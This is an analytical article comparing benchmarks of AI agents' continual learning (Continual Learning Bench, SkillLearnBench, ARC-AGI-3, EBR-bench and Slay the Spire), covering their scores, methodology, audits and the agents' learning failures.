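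The memory systems added surprisingly little. The fairest comparison is between methods that used the same model. With GPT-5.4, ACE cost more than three times as much as plain history and achieved less than half the gain. Mem0 matched plain history at the same cost. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. This holds for ACE and the GPT-5.4 notepad but is too strong for Mem0. A better model also doesn't necessarily learn more. Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, though their intervals overlap.

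The figures on Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard differ from those in the paper. Newer models are not the reason, because the top entries were already the same in June. The radio monitoring totals are the same in both, so the difference must come from another of the six sequences or from how the six are combined. The patient studies sequence is a likely source, because its maximum score is so low that a small loss becomes a large percentage. In the paper, GPT-5.4 with a notepad has a normalized gain of about −48% on that sequence, which lowers its overall average by eight points, and its overall gain on the leaderboard is eight points higher. This would not explain every change. The safest summary is that the best gain was about 24% or 25%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 is ahead of plain history in both sets of figures, but the intervals are too wide to show that it is better.

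### How the agents went wrong

One common failure was overreacting to the latest result instead of building on what was learned in earlier years. In the sales sequence, an agent decided its forecast for king-size bed frames in New York had been too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. The next year it decided this was too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year, from 321 frames to 580. An experienced forecaster would probably have settled somewhere in between. The overall score still stayed near 0.94, because bed frames in one city were a small part of the forecast.

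Agents also held on to early beliefs for too long. Asawa told Snorkel AI that some models picked up a misleading pattern early in a sequence and kept acting on it despite many rounds of contrary evidence. In the database sequence, they struggled to revise what they knew even after being told that the database had changed. Like overreacting, this is a failure to judge how much weight evidence deserves. A single sales figure deserves less weight than several years of sales, and an old note about a table deserves very little once someone has reorganised the table.

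In other cases the agent had useful information but did not apply it. By the fifteenth patient study, one agent had seen studies that recorded family history, test scores and a relevant protein. The new study lacked these measurements, so the agent needed evidence from the earlier studies to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 groups. Instead, it decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same three survival rates. It scored barely better than a program that always reports the study's average.

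Keeping notes could make an agent perform much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds over the poker sequence when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. The opponent changes four times during the sequence, so the agent may have been applying notes about one opponent to another, although the published results do not establish this. The same notepad did very well in sales forecasting, where the underlying growth rates stay constant. It also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest stability of any system, which means its notes helped most on the first task after a change, averaged over all six sequences.

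In an August 2026 talk, Asawa suggested two reasons why plain history might beat more elaborate methods. An agent that has written down a conclusion may trust it too much and find it harder to revise than a raw record of what happened. Extra processing can also fill the context window with irrelevant material. He offered these reasons as intuition and said he would need to study particular failures to give a full answer.

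### Results from newer models

The leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems in late November 2026. Leaderboards for other benchmarks on the same site already included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but no model released since June had a published score across all six sequences of Continual Learning Bench. The 25.4% figure therefore comes from models from early 2026 or before, so it is weak evidence about what agents could do by December.

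Anthropic has run part of the benchmark itself. Asawa told Snorkel AI in June that the company had found its Fable model ahead of Opus and Sonnet models when each managed its own memory. Anthropic published *The components of agent memory* (2026) in November. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* that the company found memory considerably improved the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the database questions. This suggests that the leaderboard is out of date, but the result covers only one of the six sequences, and Anthropic was testing its own models.

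Continual-ARC, the benchmark of recurring grid puzzles from Lenton and colleagues, provides some independent evidence. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports results for three agent scaffolds running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. With standard settings, the scaffolds' memories produced almost no savings when a puzzle returned. One scaffold loaded its notes on practically every return, but they contained only general advice. Another never created its long-term store in 600 sessions. When the testers told the agents to store one working program for each puzzle, the same scaffolds achieved between 17% and 62% of the possible savings.

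An agent can save the right information and still fail to retrieve it when needed. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a scaffold that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but chose six entries from its memory before seeing the next task. Of the 154 times a puzzle came back and its rule was available, the six entries included that rule only 40 times. These agents could evidently use good notes, but they did not reliably decide for themselves what to write or find it again later. An employer can fix part of this with better instructions, but someone then has to work out what is worth remembering in each job, which a human employee would usually do without help.

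### Months of work, human learners and changing weights

The sequences are short compared with a job, ranging from 12 to 120 tasks. The bug reports from each project span up to a year of its development, but the agent handles them one after another. Short sequences favour plain history, which works best when the whole record fits into the context window. Six months of work by Patel's video editor would fill that window many times over. Asawa wants to extend the benchmark to hundreds or thousands of tasks, partly to see whether plain history gets worse, but longer sequences cost more to run.

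There is also no published human baseline. In late November, Asawa and colleagues said on their leaderboard page that they were working on measuring human performance for some of the sequences, but they gave no results. Until human results are published, nobody can say whether a gain of 25% is poor. A person might easily spot a poker opponent who never folds but make little progress on the patient studies.

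All 12 systems keep their weights fixed, so the results cannot show whether agents would learn more by changing them. Asawa said he left out systems that change their weights because he was short of computing hardware and lacked methods he thought were ready for realistic tasks. He also hopes to add work that depends on a particular person's preferences, as Patel's editing does, but a repeatable test of such work needs a simulated user, and he considers real users very hard to imitate.

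## Adapting to unfamiliar tools and to changes in them

New employees usually have to learn some software that nobody outside the company uses, such as an ordering system that a former colleague wrote. Tools like this are a good test of learning on the job because a model's training cannot have covered them. The documentation is often incomplete or wrong, so an agent has to learn some things by trial and error. The tools also change, sometimes without notice, and an agent then has to realise that something it learned is no longer true.

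Companies rarely let outsiders publish their private tools, so researchers build imitations. The 40 database questions in Continual Learning Bench are a close one.

### A database with undocumented conventions

Asawa and colleagues built the database from public Amazon data on office products, electronics and musical instruments, with 50,000 products from each group. It has ten tables, and the agent starts without a description of any of them. An expert wrote the questions by hand, such as how many verified purchases there are in electronics.

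The column names are short codes, such as "prc" for price and "vrf" for verified, whose meanings a model can probably guess. The inconsistencies between product groups are harder to handle. The database stores their prices in different units, and it has no attributes table for electronics and no category table for musical instruments, so a query that works for one group may fail for another. It also contains decoys, including a column of outdated average ratings that covers only 30% of office products.

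An ideal learner might spend seven queries on its first question, mostly to list tables and inspect columns. With a budget of 15 queries, a correct answer would score 1 − 7/15, or 0.53. By the eighth question, the learner would know where electronics reviews are and what "vrf" means, so it could count the verified purchases with a single query and score 0.93. Even an agent that knows every table usually has to run one query per question, so the practical maximum over 40 questions is about 37 points.

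After question 20, a simulated migration makes four changes:

- Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old price column stays.
- The attributes table for musical instruments loses some rows and gets a new name that marks it as obsolete, and a replacement table appears.
- Review dates for musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old timestamps disappear.
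- Office product reviews get a new column for verified status, with entries in only 70% of rows.

A query that uses the renamed table's old name produces an error, so any agent would notice. The old price column is more dangerous because a query that worked before the migration still runs but returns a plausible but outdated price. Similarly, a count that relies on the old timestamps comes out too low without warning.

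The ideal learner would guard against this by rechecking a table's columns before relying on them. The extra query lowers its score from 0.93 to 0.87, while a wrong answer scores zero. If one look would reveal a change, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance that the agent's knowledge is out of date exceeds one in 14. After the first sign of a migration, the agent should therefore recheck each table once, then return to answering with one query.

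The tested systems fell far short of this. The table gives their total scores over the 40 questions. The last column is the normalized gain, calculated from the published totals.

| Method | Model | Without history | With history | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.2 | 22.1 | 44% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 4.3 | 17.2 | 36% |
| Plain history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.1 | 15.7 | 28% |
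| Plain history | Gemini 3 Flash | 3.5 | 15.0 | 32% |
| Plain history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 15.0 | 25% |
| Plain history | GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 24% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 6.0 | 12.4 | 19% |
| Plain history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 11.6 | 19% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 11% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 9.6 | 17% |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.2 | 8.5 | 12% |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 7% |

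All 12 systems did better with their history. Claude Code, which may have learned nothing from the software bugs, finished seven points ahead of the same model with plain history, a gap well outside the margin of error. Mem0 also beat plain history with the same model, though less clearly. Database conventions are short, separate facts, which may suit a program that extracts facts automatically. The notepad did worse than plain history with all three models that used both. Spending more did not help either. Gemini 3 Flash cost 40 cents per run and gained nearly five times as much as ACE, which cost $8.80.

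Much of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain with plain history came from scoring zero on fewer questions, rather than from using fewer queries. Without its history, the model often scored zero because it answered wrongly or ran out of queries.

The results show much less about how agents handled the migration. Agents had trouble revising what they knew, but the totals that Asawa and colleagues published combine the questions from before and after the change. Claude Code must have got some of the later questions right, because its total is higher than the 20 points available from the first 20 questions. The other 11 systems could have reached their totals without a correct answer after the migration, though this is unlikely, since the same models scored some points even with no memory. The benchmark's stability measure doesn't help much, because it counts only one question after the migration, question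 21.

### Writing instructions for next time

An employee who has worked out an awkward procedure can write it down. Developers call the agent's equivalent a "skill", which is a document the agent can open when it needs instructions for a type of task. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents write their own skills.

The benchmark has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms, checking software for vulnerable components and planning schedules. Each task has two to six versions with different details, making 100 versions in all. An agent sees the instructions and one version, then writes a skill. A separate agent, always running Claude Sonnet 4.6, uses that skill on every version. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent failed at least half the time without a skill but could complete with a human-written one.

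The testers judge the result in three stages. First, a language model checks how much of the essential knowledge the skill contains. The testers then look at whether the second agent opens the skill and follows the right steps. Finally, a program checks whether the agent completed the task. The testers can therefore trace a failure to a missing instruction, a skill the agent ignored, or a mistake in carrying out the steps.

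Six models wrote skills in four ways. The table shows the averages across models.

| Source of the skill | Essential points covered | Skills the agent opened | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | – | – | 10% |
| Agent, in one pass | 37% | 71% | 30% |
| Agent, revised after its own attempt | 37% | 67% | 31% |
| Agent, revised with a teacher's help | 40% | 60% | 27% |
| Agent, following Anthropic's procedure for writing skills | 41% | 84% | 27% |
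| Human | 93% | 88% | 75% |

All four methods beat having no skill, but that doesn't show that agents learn on the job. An agent that writes a skill in one pass hasn't yet attempted the task, so it writes down what it already knows or can infer from the example. Trying the task and revising the skill raised the average by less than one percentage point. The best single result, 39%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing in one pass, which closed 45% of the gap between having no skill and having a human-written one.

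Zhong and colleagues conclude that an agent improves with outside feedback but eventually gets worse if it only reviews its own work. They base this on a longer experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised its skills over four rounds. Its results rose steadily with a teacher, but without one they rose briefly and then fell sharply. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiment covered only three office tasks, and the teacher could consult the human-written skill. In the main results, skills written with a teacher's help did slightly worse on average than those written in one pass, partly because the second agent opened fewer of them.

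A bad skill can also make an agent perform worse. On the two tasks in the utilities category (organising files and running a temperature simulation), the agent succeeded 17% of the time with no skill and less often with skills from any of the four methods.

The agent was good at following instructions, as the human-written skills show, but it had difficulty getting good ones from another agent. A third of the human-written skills included scripts that the agent could run, while almost all the agent-written ones were plain text. For an unfamiliar tool, a working script is often more useful than a description of one, just as stored programs were more useful than descriptions for the recurring puzzles in Continual-ARC.

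SkillLearnBench tests adaptation to a private tool less well than the database does. As Asawa and colleagues point out, its designers, like LifelongAgentBench's, fixed the types of skill in advance. SkillLearnBench's tasks also never change, so a skill cannot go out of date.

### Learning unexplained rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a benchmark of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. Of these, 25 are public. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. It has to discover what the actions do and how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

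The score measures how quickly the agent learns, counting every move it makes, including its experiments. For each completed level,

level score = (human moves / agent's moves)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between moves is free.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two finished every level, which is why it says that humans can solve all the games. The human figure in the formula is roughly the median among only those people who completed the level, so a score of 100% is better than an average person would get.

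Scores rose from near zero to the human level within months. The table gives results on the 55 games the foundation uses to test commercial models.

| Model | Results published | Standard set-up | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
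| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. For the September results, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) also reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

In the standard set-up, the model carries only the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next. The other set-up preserves its earlier reasoning and compacts the record when it gets long. At the same level of effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with notes and 98.6% for about $17,000 with its reasoning preserved. The notes evidently left out things the model needed later, much as the notepad did in the database task.

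OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The scaffold explains only part of GPT-6 Astra's score, though a later headline in The Next Web credited the scaffold instead of the model (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, where "harness" means scaffold). Under the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Even tripling the 13.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved on the easier public games would give only about 40%.

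Results from another scaffold suggest how agents learn the rules. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test its predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games. That score somewhat overstates the method's success because the researchers reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra do something similar without being made to. It turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them.

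Some of the progress may come from practice on similar games, as the foundation believes happened with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number, although its instructions had not said which colour each number stood for. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such practice less useful. A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games, though nobody outside a company could prepare a model for its ordering system in this way.

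### Reading, exploring and remembering

An agent that uses an unfamiliar tool correctly may have read the manual, worked the tool out by trial, or remembered it from an earlier task. The difference matters to an employer because reading fails when the manual is wrong, and an agent that explores well but remembers nothing has to work the tool out again every day.

ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests exploration. An agent needs memory to carry rules from one level to the next, but the designers make the games as different as possible, so little of what it learns in one is useful in another. An agent could get a perfect score and still forget the whole game by the next day. In SkillLearnBench, the runs with human-written skills mostly test reading, and the agents did well. The database task has no manual, and comparing runs with and without history separates what the agent remembers from what it can rediscover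 each time. Of the three, only the database task includes drift.

None of them shows how much experience would add for an agent that also has a manual. A tester could find out by running the same tasks with each of the four combinations of manual or no manual and memory or no memory. If an agent with the manual and no memory did as well as an experienced agent, reading would adequately replace learning on the job, as Amodei expects for much office work. The tester could then change the tool without updating the manual. An agent that learns should come to distrust the outdated parts, while one that only reads would keep making the same mistake.

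A trial on a private tool that a company really uses would be even more convincing. The tool's oddities would have built up over years, rather than being designed to be discoverable. Changes would be small and irregular. Feedback would often be late. A wrong price might be noticed only when a customer disputed the invoice, whereas the agent in the database task soon learns whether its answer was right. The agent could also ask colleagues, and learning whom to ask is part of most jobs. New employees learning the same tool would provide the human comparison that the database task lacks.

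In such a trial, the company would have to use the same version of the model throughout, because if the supplier upgraded it halfway through, the improvement could look like learning. The company would also need a stateless baseline, in case the tool itself improved. Outsiders could not repeat the trial without access to the tool, but publishing the tool would let developers train on it, which would spoil it for the next test.

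## Practice at an unfamiliar game

An obscure board game avoids some of the difficulties of testing agents on a company's private tools. A model is unlikely to have learned to play the game well in training, yet a tester can restart it as often as necessary and score every attempt the same way. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes one such test, in which agents replay a game about exploring a wilderness and only the last playthroughs count.

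Ou and Burnham (2026) chose Earthborne Rangers for *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* because they wanted a game that models would play poorly at first, but with nothing obvious to stop them from improving. The game consists almost entirely of cards, which helps because many models handle text better than pictures. The player has to plan on two scales, building a deck beforehand and then using it well turn by turn. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play the part of the game used in the test and may need dozens of attempts to master it.

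Ou and Burnham argue that learning a game from scratch resembles learning a new job. In both, a person has to find an approach that works, and the results may come long after the decisions that caused them. But the game has a full rulebook and stays the same from one playthrough to the next, so agents don't face the poor documentation or the changes over time that make private tools hard to learn.

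### Objectives and fatigue

Each playthrough covers the first five in-game days of a 20-to-25-day campaign. The score is the number of objectives the agent achieves out of 21, which include completing missions, unlocking rewards and triggering notable events. The agent has to discover the objectives itself. It can consult the rulebook, a glossary, a card search and a map, and it can keep notes in a folder that it can reopen in later playthroughs. In the standard version of the test, the agent gets no advice on how to play well.

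Much of the difficulty comes from a rule about fatigue. The player starts with a deck of 24 cards. When an animal or obstacle harms the player, cards move from the top of the deck to a fatigue pile, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, remaining time and supply of useful actions. A skilled player deals with threats efficiently each round before pursuing objectives. Ou and Burnham found that agents often pursued objectives first, took avoidable fatigue and underused their cards.

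| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

The 1 is presumably the card that a player draws each round. An agent that learned to halve its fatigue, from 2.1 to 1.05, would play nearly 12 rounds a day instead of fewer than 8. Over five days, it would have about 20 extra rounds to pursue objectives, so even a modest improvement in basic tactics should measurably raise the score.

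### Flat scores in July 2026

Ou and Burnham had seen very little evidence of learning when they published their results on 1 July 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played up to 30 times in a row. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives one experienced player had achieved, and their basic tactics did not improve.

Ou and Burnham expected the agents to beat many newcomers, who they guessed would achieve between zero and eight objectives on a first attempt, probably towards the lower end. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 by starting higher rather than by learning more. The estimates were noisy because each model had only one to three runs, and Ou and Burnham thought the older GPT-5.2 might be about as good as GPT-5.5.

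The curves did not even rise at the end, as they should have if the agents had experimented first and then played to win. The agents' choice of decks suggests why. A player picks one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which makes 32 broad types of deck. The strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. In a run of 30 playthroughs, an agent could have tried 24 types before the scored playthroughs began, but each model used the same type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and in some cases in all of them. Newer models did not experiment more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Claude Opus 4.8.

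From its 21st to its 24th playthrough, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped practising and ended each game as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones. EBR-bench therefore measures whether agents choose to practise sensibly as well as whether they can learn from practice. An employer would care about both, but a developer might find it easier to fix poor exploration than an inability to learn.

Ou and Burnham also wrote the agents a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of, so that the agents wouldn't have to learn it themselves. With the guide, the agents achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives than without it, which Ou and Burnham considered a modest gain from what was practically an answer key. In late July, Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to take in the game, which had a larger effect.

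So the original guide was part of the problem. Unlike in Patel's saxophone story, good written advice helped the agents when it was specific enough. But an expert had to write it, whereas a good employee would have worked out much of it after several attempts.

Ou and Burnham acknowledged that a better set-up might produce better play. They had briefly tried letting agents run code, and had also tried replacing their own simple scaffold with Claude Code and Codex, but neither change improved play significantly. They thought models were still limited by what their training had covered. They also thought it plausible that training focused on such games would raise the scores, and that AI companies hadn't made such training a priority.

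### Ten playthroughs against two

Epoch AI revised the test on 27 July. It began running each model at least ten times and scoring the better of the last two playthroughs, instead of averaging the last fifth. It also added the short runs of two playthroughs. It calls the difference between an agent's scores on long and short runs the learning score. That summer, learning scores were either indistinguishable from zero or negative.

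These runs are much longer than the sequences in Continual Learning Bench. Each playthrough fills the context window several times, so the software compacts the agent's history more than once per game. The agent therefore can't use plain history, the method that did so well in Continual Learning Bench. It can use a lesson from the first game in the tenth only if it wrote the lesson down or the lesson survived a long chain of summaries. This is closer to the situation of Patel's video editor after months of work.

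The timing of compaction made a large difference to two models' scores. In August, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of the model's maximum context. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower, or 2.5 objectives. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each improved by less than one objective. GPT-5.5's result fits Patel's remark to Amodei that models get worse as their context grows, though Claude Fable 5 evidently benefited from the extra context.

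A software setting could therefore change the score as much as a strategy guide had. But the setting probably does not explain the flat curves from July, because those runs used the 250,000-token threshold, which was the better one for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

### How people did

The July comparison with human play relied on one experienced player's recollections. From 15 July to 15 August, Epoch AI collected better evidence by paying 15 people to play under nearly the same conditions as the agents. It recruited them from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. Their experience with games in general, and with Earthborne Rangers in particular, varied.

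Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for achieving at least 10 objectives or 50% for at least 15. Epoch AI labelled the 10-objective level "better than AI", suggesting it considered the agents weak at the time. Participants played through a text-based website that ran on the same game engine, with somewhat clearer formatting, and the organisers strongly discouraged them from looking for help online. Like the agents, they had ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted. They could stop early if they announced beforehand which two playthroughs would count, so that they couldn't pick their best games afterwards.

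Epoch AI excluded two participants who dropped out early, which left 13. If those two left because they were struggling, the published average is higher than it would have been with them included. The remaining 13 were acquaintances of game researchers, so they were not typical beginners either. The study gives a good idea of what motivated people can achieve in a few dozen hours, but only a weak estimate of how fast an average new player learns.

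The learning scores of people and agents are not directly comparable. Epoch AI can start a fresh copy of an agent for the short run, but it cannot erase what a person has learned. It therefore measures a person's learning by subtracting the better of their first two scores from the better of their last two. The participants knew that their early games didn't count, so they may have experimented instead of trying to score, which would make their improvement look too large.

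Suppose a person could achieve six objectives straight away if necessary, but explores and achieves only four, then finishes with 14. The method for people gives a learning score of 10. The method for agents, which would have made the person try to score from the start, gives 8. (These numbers are invented.)

Epoch AI acknowledges this problem but thinks it is small. Its researchers read records of the human games and found no one who treated the early ones as throwaways, and they expected low early scores anyway because the game is hard to learn. This is reasonable, but a person can try hard with an untested deck and still score less than they could have. A partial remedy would be to calculate the agents' learning the same way as the participants', from the first and last games of a long run. Both figures would then include the effect of early exploration, though not necessarily to the same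 degree.

Until 21 August, the agents' instructions also made it less clear than the human participants' material did that players had to discover the 21 objectives for themselves. Agents tested before then may have understood the assignment less well than the people did.

### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

The next big change came with a new model, GPT-6 Astra. It achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the summary of an October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card let it bypass much of what the test was meant to measure, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had played the card too, but none had made full use of it.

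On 22 September, Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from all the reference material. It accepted that the strategy was legitimate, and its best human participant had used it too, but it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". The ban did not significantly change the scores of several other leading models that it checked. Most of the older results on the leaderboard therefore still come from the unrestricted game. The results for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 come from the restricted game.

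Banning the card makes sense for a test of tactics but is more debatable for a test of learning on the job. An employee who discovers that one form makes five others unnecessary has learned something valuable, and an employer would not forbid that form to test how well the employee fills in the others. Still, a perfect score doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra discovered the strategy through practice. It could have seen the card's potential by reading the card list before its first game, which would suggest ability rather than learning. Comparing long and short runs with the card allowed would help settle this. If GPT-6 Astra did equally well in both, the eight practice games contributed little.

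Epoch AI reports that, since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best person, who completed all 21 objectives. But that person relied on the card, so an agent that now plays without it faces a harder game.

### Learning scores by October

Good scores could still have come entirely from better play in the first game, as the improvement up to July had. But in October, Epoch AI reported that practice had begun to help. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models achieved two to three more. The researchers also saw more capable models take better notes.

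The title of Ou and Burnham's July article is therefore out of date. An agent gained five objectives, almost a quarter of the maximum score, from its own practice. In July, an expert's written advice added at most 3.5 objectives. The comparison is rough because the models and the scoring had since changed.

The five-objective gain probably overstates what is typical. It is the largest of several noisy results, so it likely includes some luck, especially since Epoch AI had cut its larger experiments from ten runs per model to five. Epoch AI also did not say which setting produced the gain. Its plans since September include runs with the card allowed, runs with it banned, and runs with it banned in which the main agent can direct up to four others. Part of Claude Opus 5.5's gain could have come from discovering the card strategy, if the card was allowed, or from dividing up the exploration,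 if it had a team.

Epoch AI introduced the teams because it had seen agents try the same strategies repeatedly. The main agent decides whether to play or delegate, and up to four games can run at once. The main agent cannot start the scored games until all the practice is over. A team might well try more decks, but any resulting gain would be the team's rather than a single agent's.

### The audit and Epoch AI's replies

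Around the end of July, Generality Labs, an independent company, audited the original version of the benchmark under a contract with Epoch AI. Its only serious complaint about the game, which it called "extremely well constructed", was a bug that Epoch AI fixed on 27 August. It was more critical of EBR-bench as a test of learning. The auditors thought the benchmark might measure continual learning, but that "under-eliciting" what agents could do weakened it. They pointed out that agents could carry lessons forward only through notes and compaction summaries, and made five suggestions.

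Running the test without notes, or without compaction, would show how much each contributes to learning. Epoch AI considers the short runs an adequate answer, since they involve far less note-taking and compaction than the long ones. It thought that switching both off would make the test impractical, because agents need several compactions to finish a single game. That reason is convincing for compaction but less so for notes, since an agent could keep playing with compaction summaries alone. The short runs show that practice helps but cannot show that notes are the reason, although Epoch AI describes the recent gains as learning through note-taking.

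One proposed change was to make agents reorganise their notes regularly. The auditors found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. Epoch AI rejected the change because it considers keeping notes in order part of the ability it wants to measure.

**Runs could include many more playthroughs.** Epoch AI tried runs of 18 playthroughs from late July but dropped them in September, because they cost much more and made little difference. At the time of the audit, though, models were not learning from ten playthroughs either, so more practice was of little use. Longer runs would be more informative with a model such as Claude Opus 5.5, because they could show whether it keeps improving after the tenth game.

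Another proposal was to warn agents before compaction and schedule it between games. An agent could then save what it needed and would not lose its place halfway through a day. Epoch AI declined this too, because it considers coping with compaction an important ability in long tasks.

Epoch AI considered a suggestion to use the same compaction method for every model and found it compelling, but decided against it. It lets models use their own developers' compaction services, because customers would probably use them in practice. A difference between two models' learning scores may therefore come partly from the software that summarises their histories.

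Epoch AI conceded that EBR-bench probably does not measure the most that agents could learn. It prefers to test models and the systems around them as they come "out of the box". This is the right way to test the complaint made by Patel, who used the same phrase for what users get from a model. If an agent sold to the public keeps poor notes, its customers will have the same trouble that Epoch AI did.

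The auditors' objection is stronger when someone uses a low score to argue that agents cannot learn. Telling an agent to tidy its notes after every game would take one sentence, and a manager would readily give a new employee the same instruction. In Continual-ARC, an instruction about what to store made a large difference. One might not work as well in a long card game, but it would be easy to try.

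### Notes in Slay the Spire

While EBR-bench curves were still flat, Anthropic reported a more encouraging result from another card game, Slay the Spire. In its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, it said that access to persistent files improved the model's performance "three times more than for Opus 4.8". According to the newsletter Natural 20's *mythos 5 just got released*, Anthropic also claimed that Claude Fable 5 reached the game's final act three times more often, presumably than Claude Opus 4.8.

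The claim about files is more relevant because it compares gains, while the claim about the final act compares scores. But a ratio doesn't show how large the gains were, and three times a tiny gain is still small. Anthropic was also advertising its own model.

In Slay the Spire, as *review slay the spire* describes it, the player climbs a tower room by room and improves a deck with rewards from battles. Each turn, the game shows what the enemy is about to do. A player who dies starts again from the bottom. Like Earthborne Rangers, the game involves cards and long chains of decisions, so it is not obvious why notes should have worked in one game and not in the other.

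The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because Ou and Burnham's flat curves did not include Claude Fable 5. They did include Claude Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic found only a third of the benefit. But the choice of model probably does not explain the whole difference, since Epoch AI was experimenting with Claude Fable 5 by early August, around the time it was finding no positive learning scores.

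Prior knowledge probably explains some of the difference. Slay the Spire came out nearly a decade ago, and models know a lot about it. A player who already understands the game can tell which mistake caused a defeat and write down something useful, while a beginner may record only that a bear attacked. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) tested how well models play it. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises the results. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

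To check how much the results depended on familiarity, Ou and Chen also had models play the sequel, which appeared in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Its skill therefore does not come only from what it has read about the original game. However, this win rate is evidence of ability, and the rapid progress came from replacing one model with the next, so neither shows that any model improved by playing.

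The experiments also measured different things. Anthropic compared play with and without files, whereas Epoch AI compared more practice with less and allowed notes in both cases. Files can help within a single game, for instance by letting an agent reread its plan after a compaction. That would raise Anthropic's figure even if the agent carried no lessons from one game to the next. It would not raise Epoch AI's learning score, because agents in the short runs have the same help.

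The games may also differ in how easily a player can tell what went wrong. In Slay the Spire, the aim is obvious and every battle tests the deck. In Earthborne Rangers, the agent has to find out what earns points, and fatigue from a careless decision may cause it to miss an objective much later. Fewer and less clear signals make it harder for the agent to know what to write down.

Practice can teach a program to play Slay the Spire. *Amber Eye*, by the programmer 8e9f, describes an engine that started with almost no knowledge of the game and won 90 of 100 sample games at a very high difficulty. It learned by adjusting its weights over about 13.8 million games, which took a month on a desktop computer. An agent with a notes folder gets only a tiny fraction of that experience, so it depends far more on understanding each game it plays.

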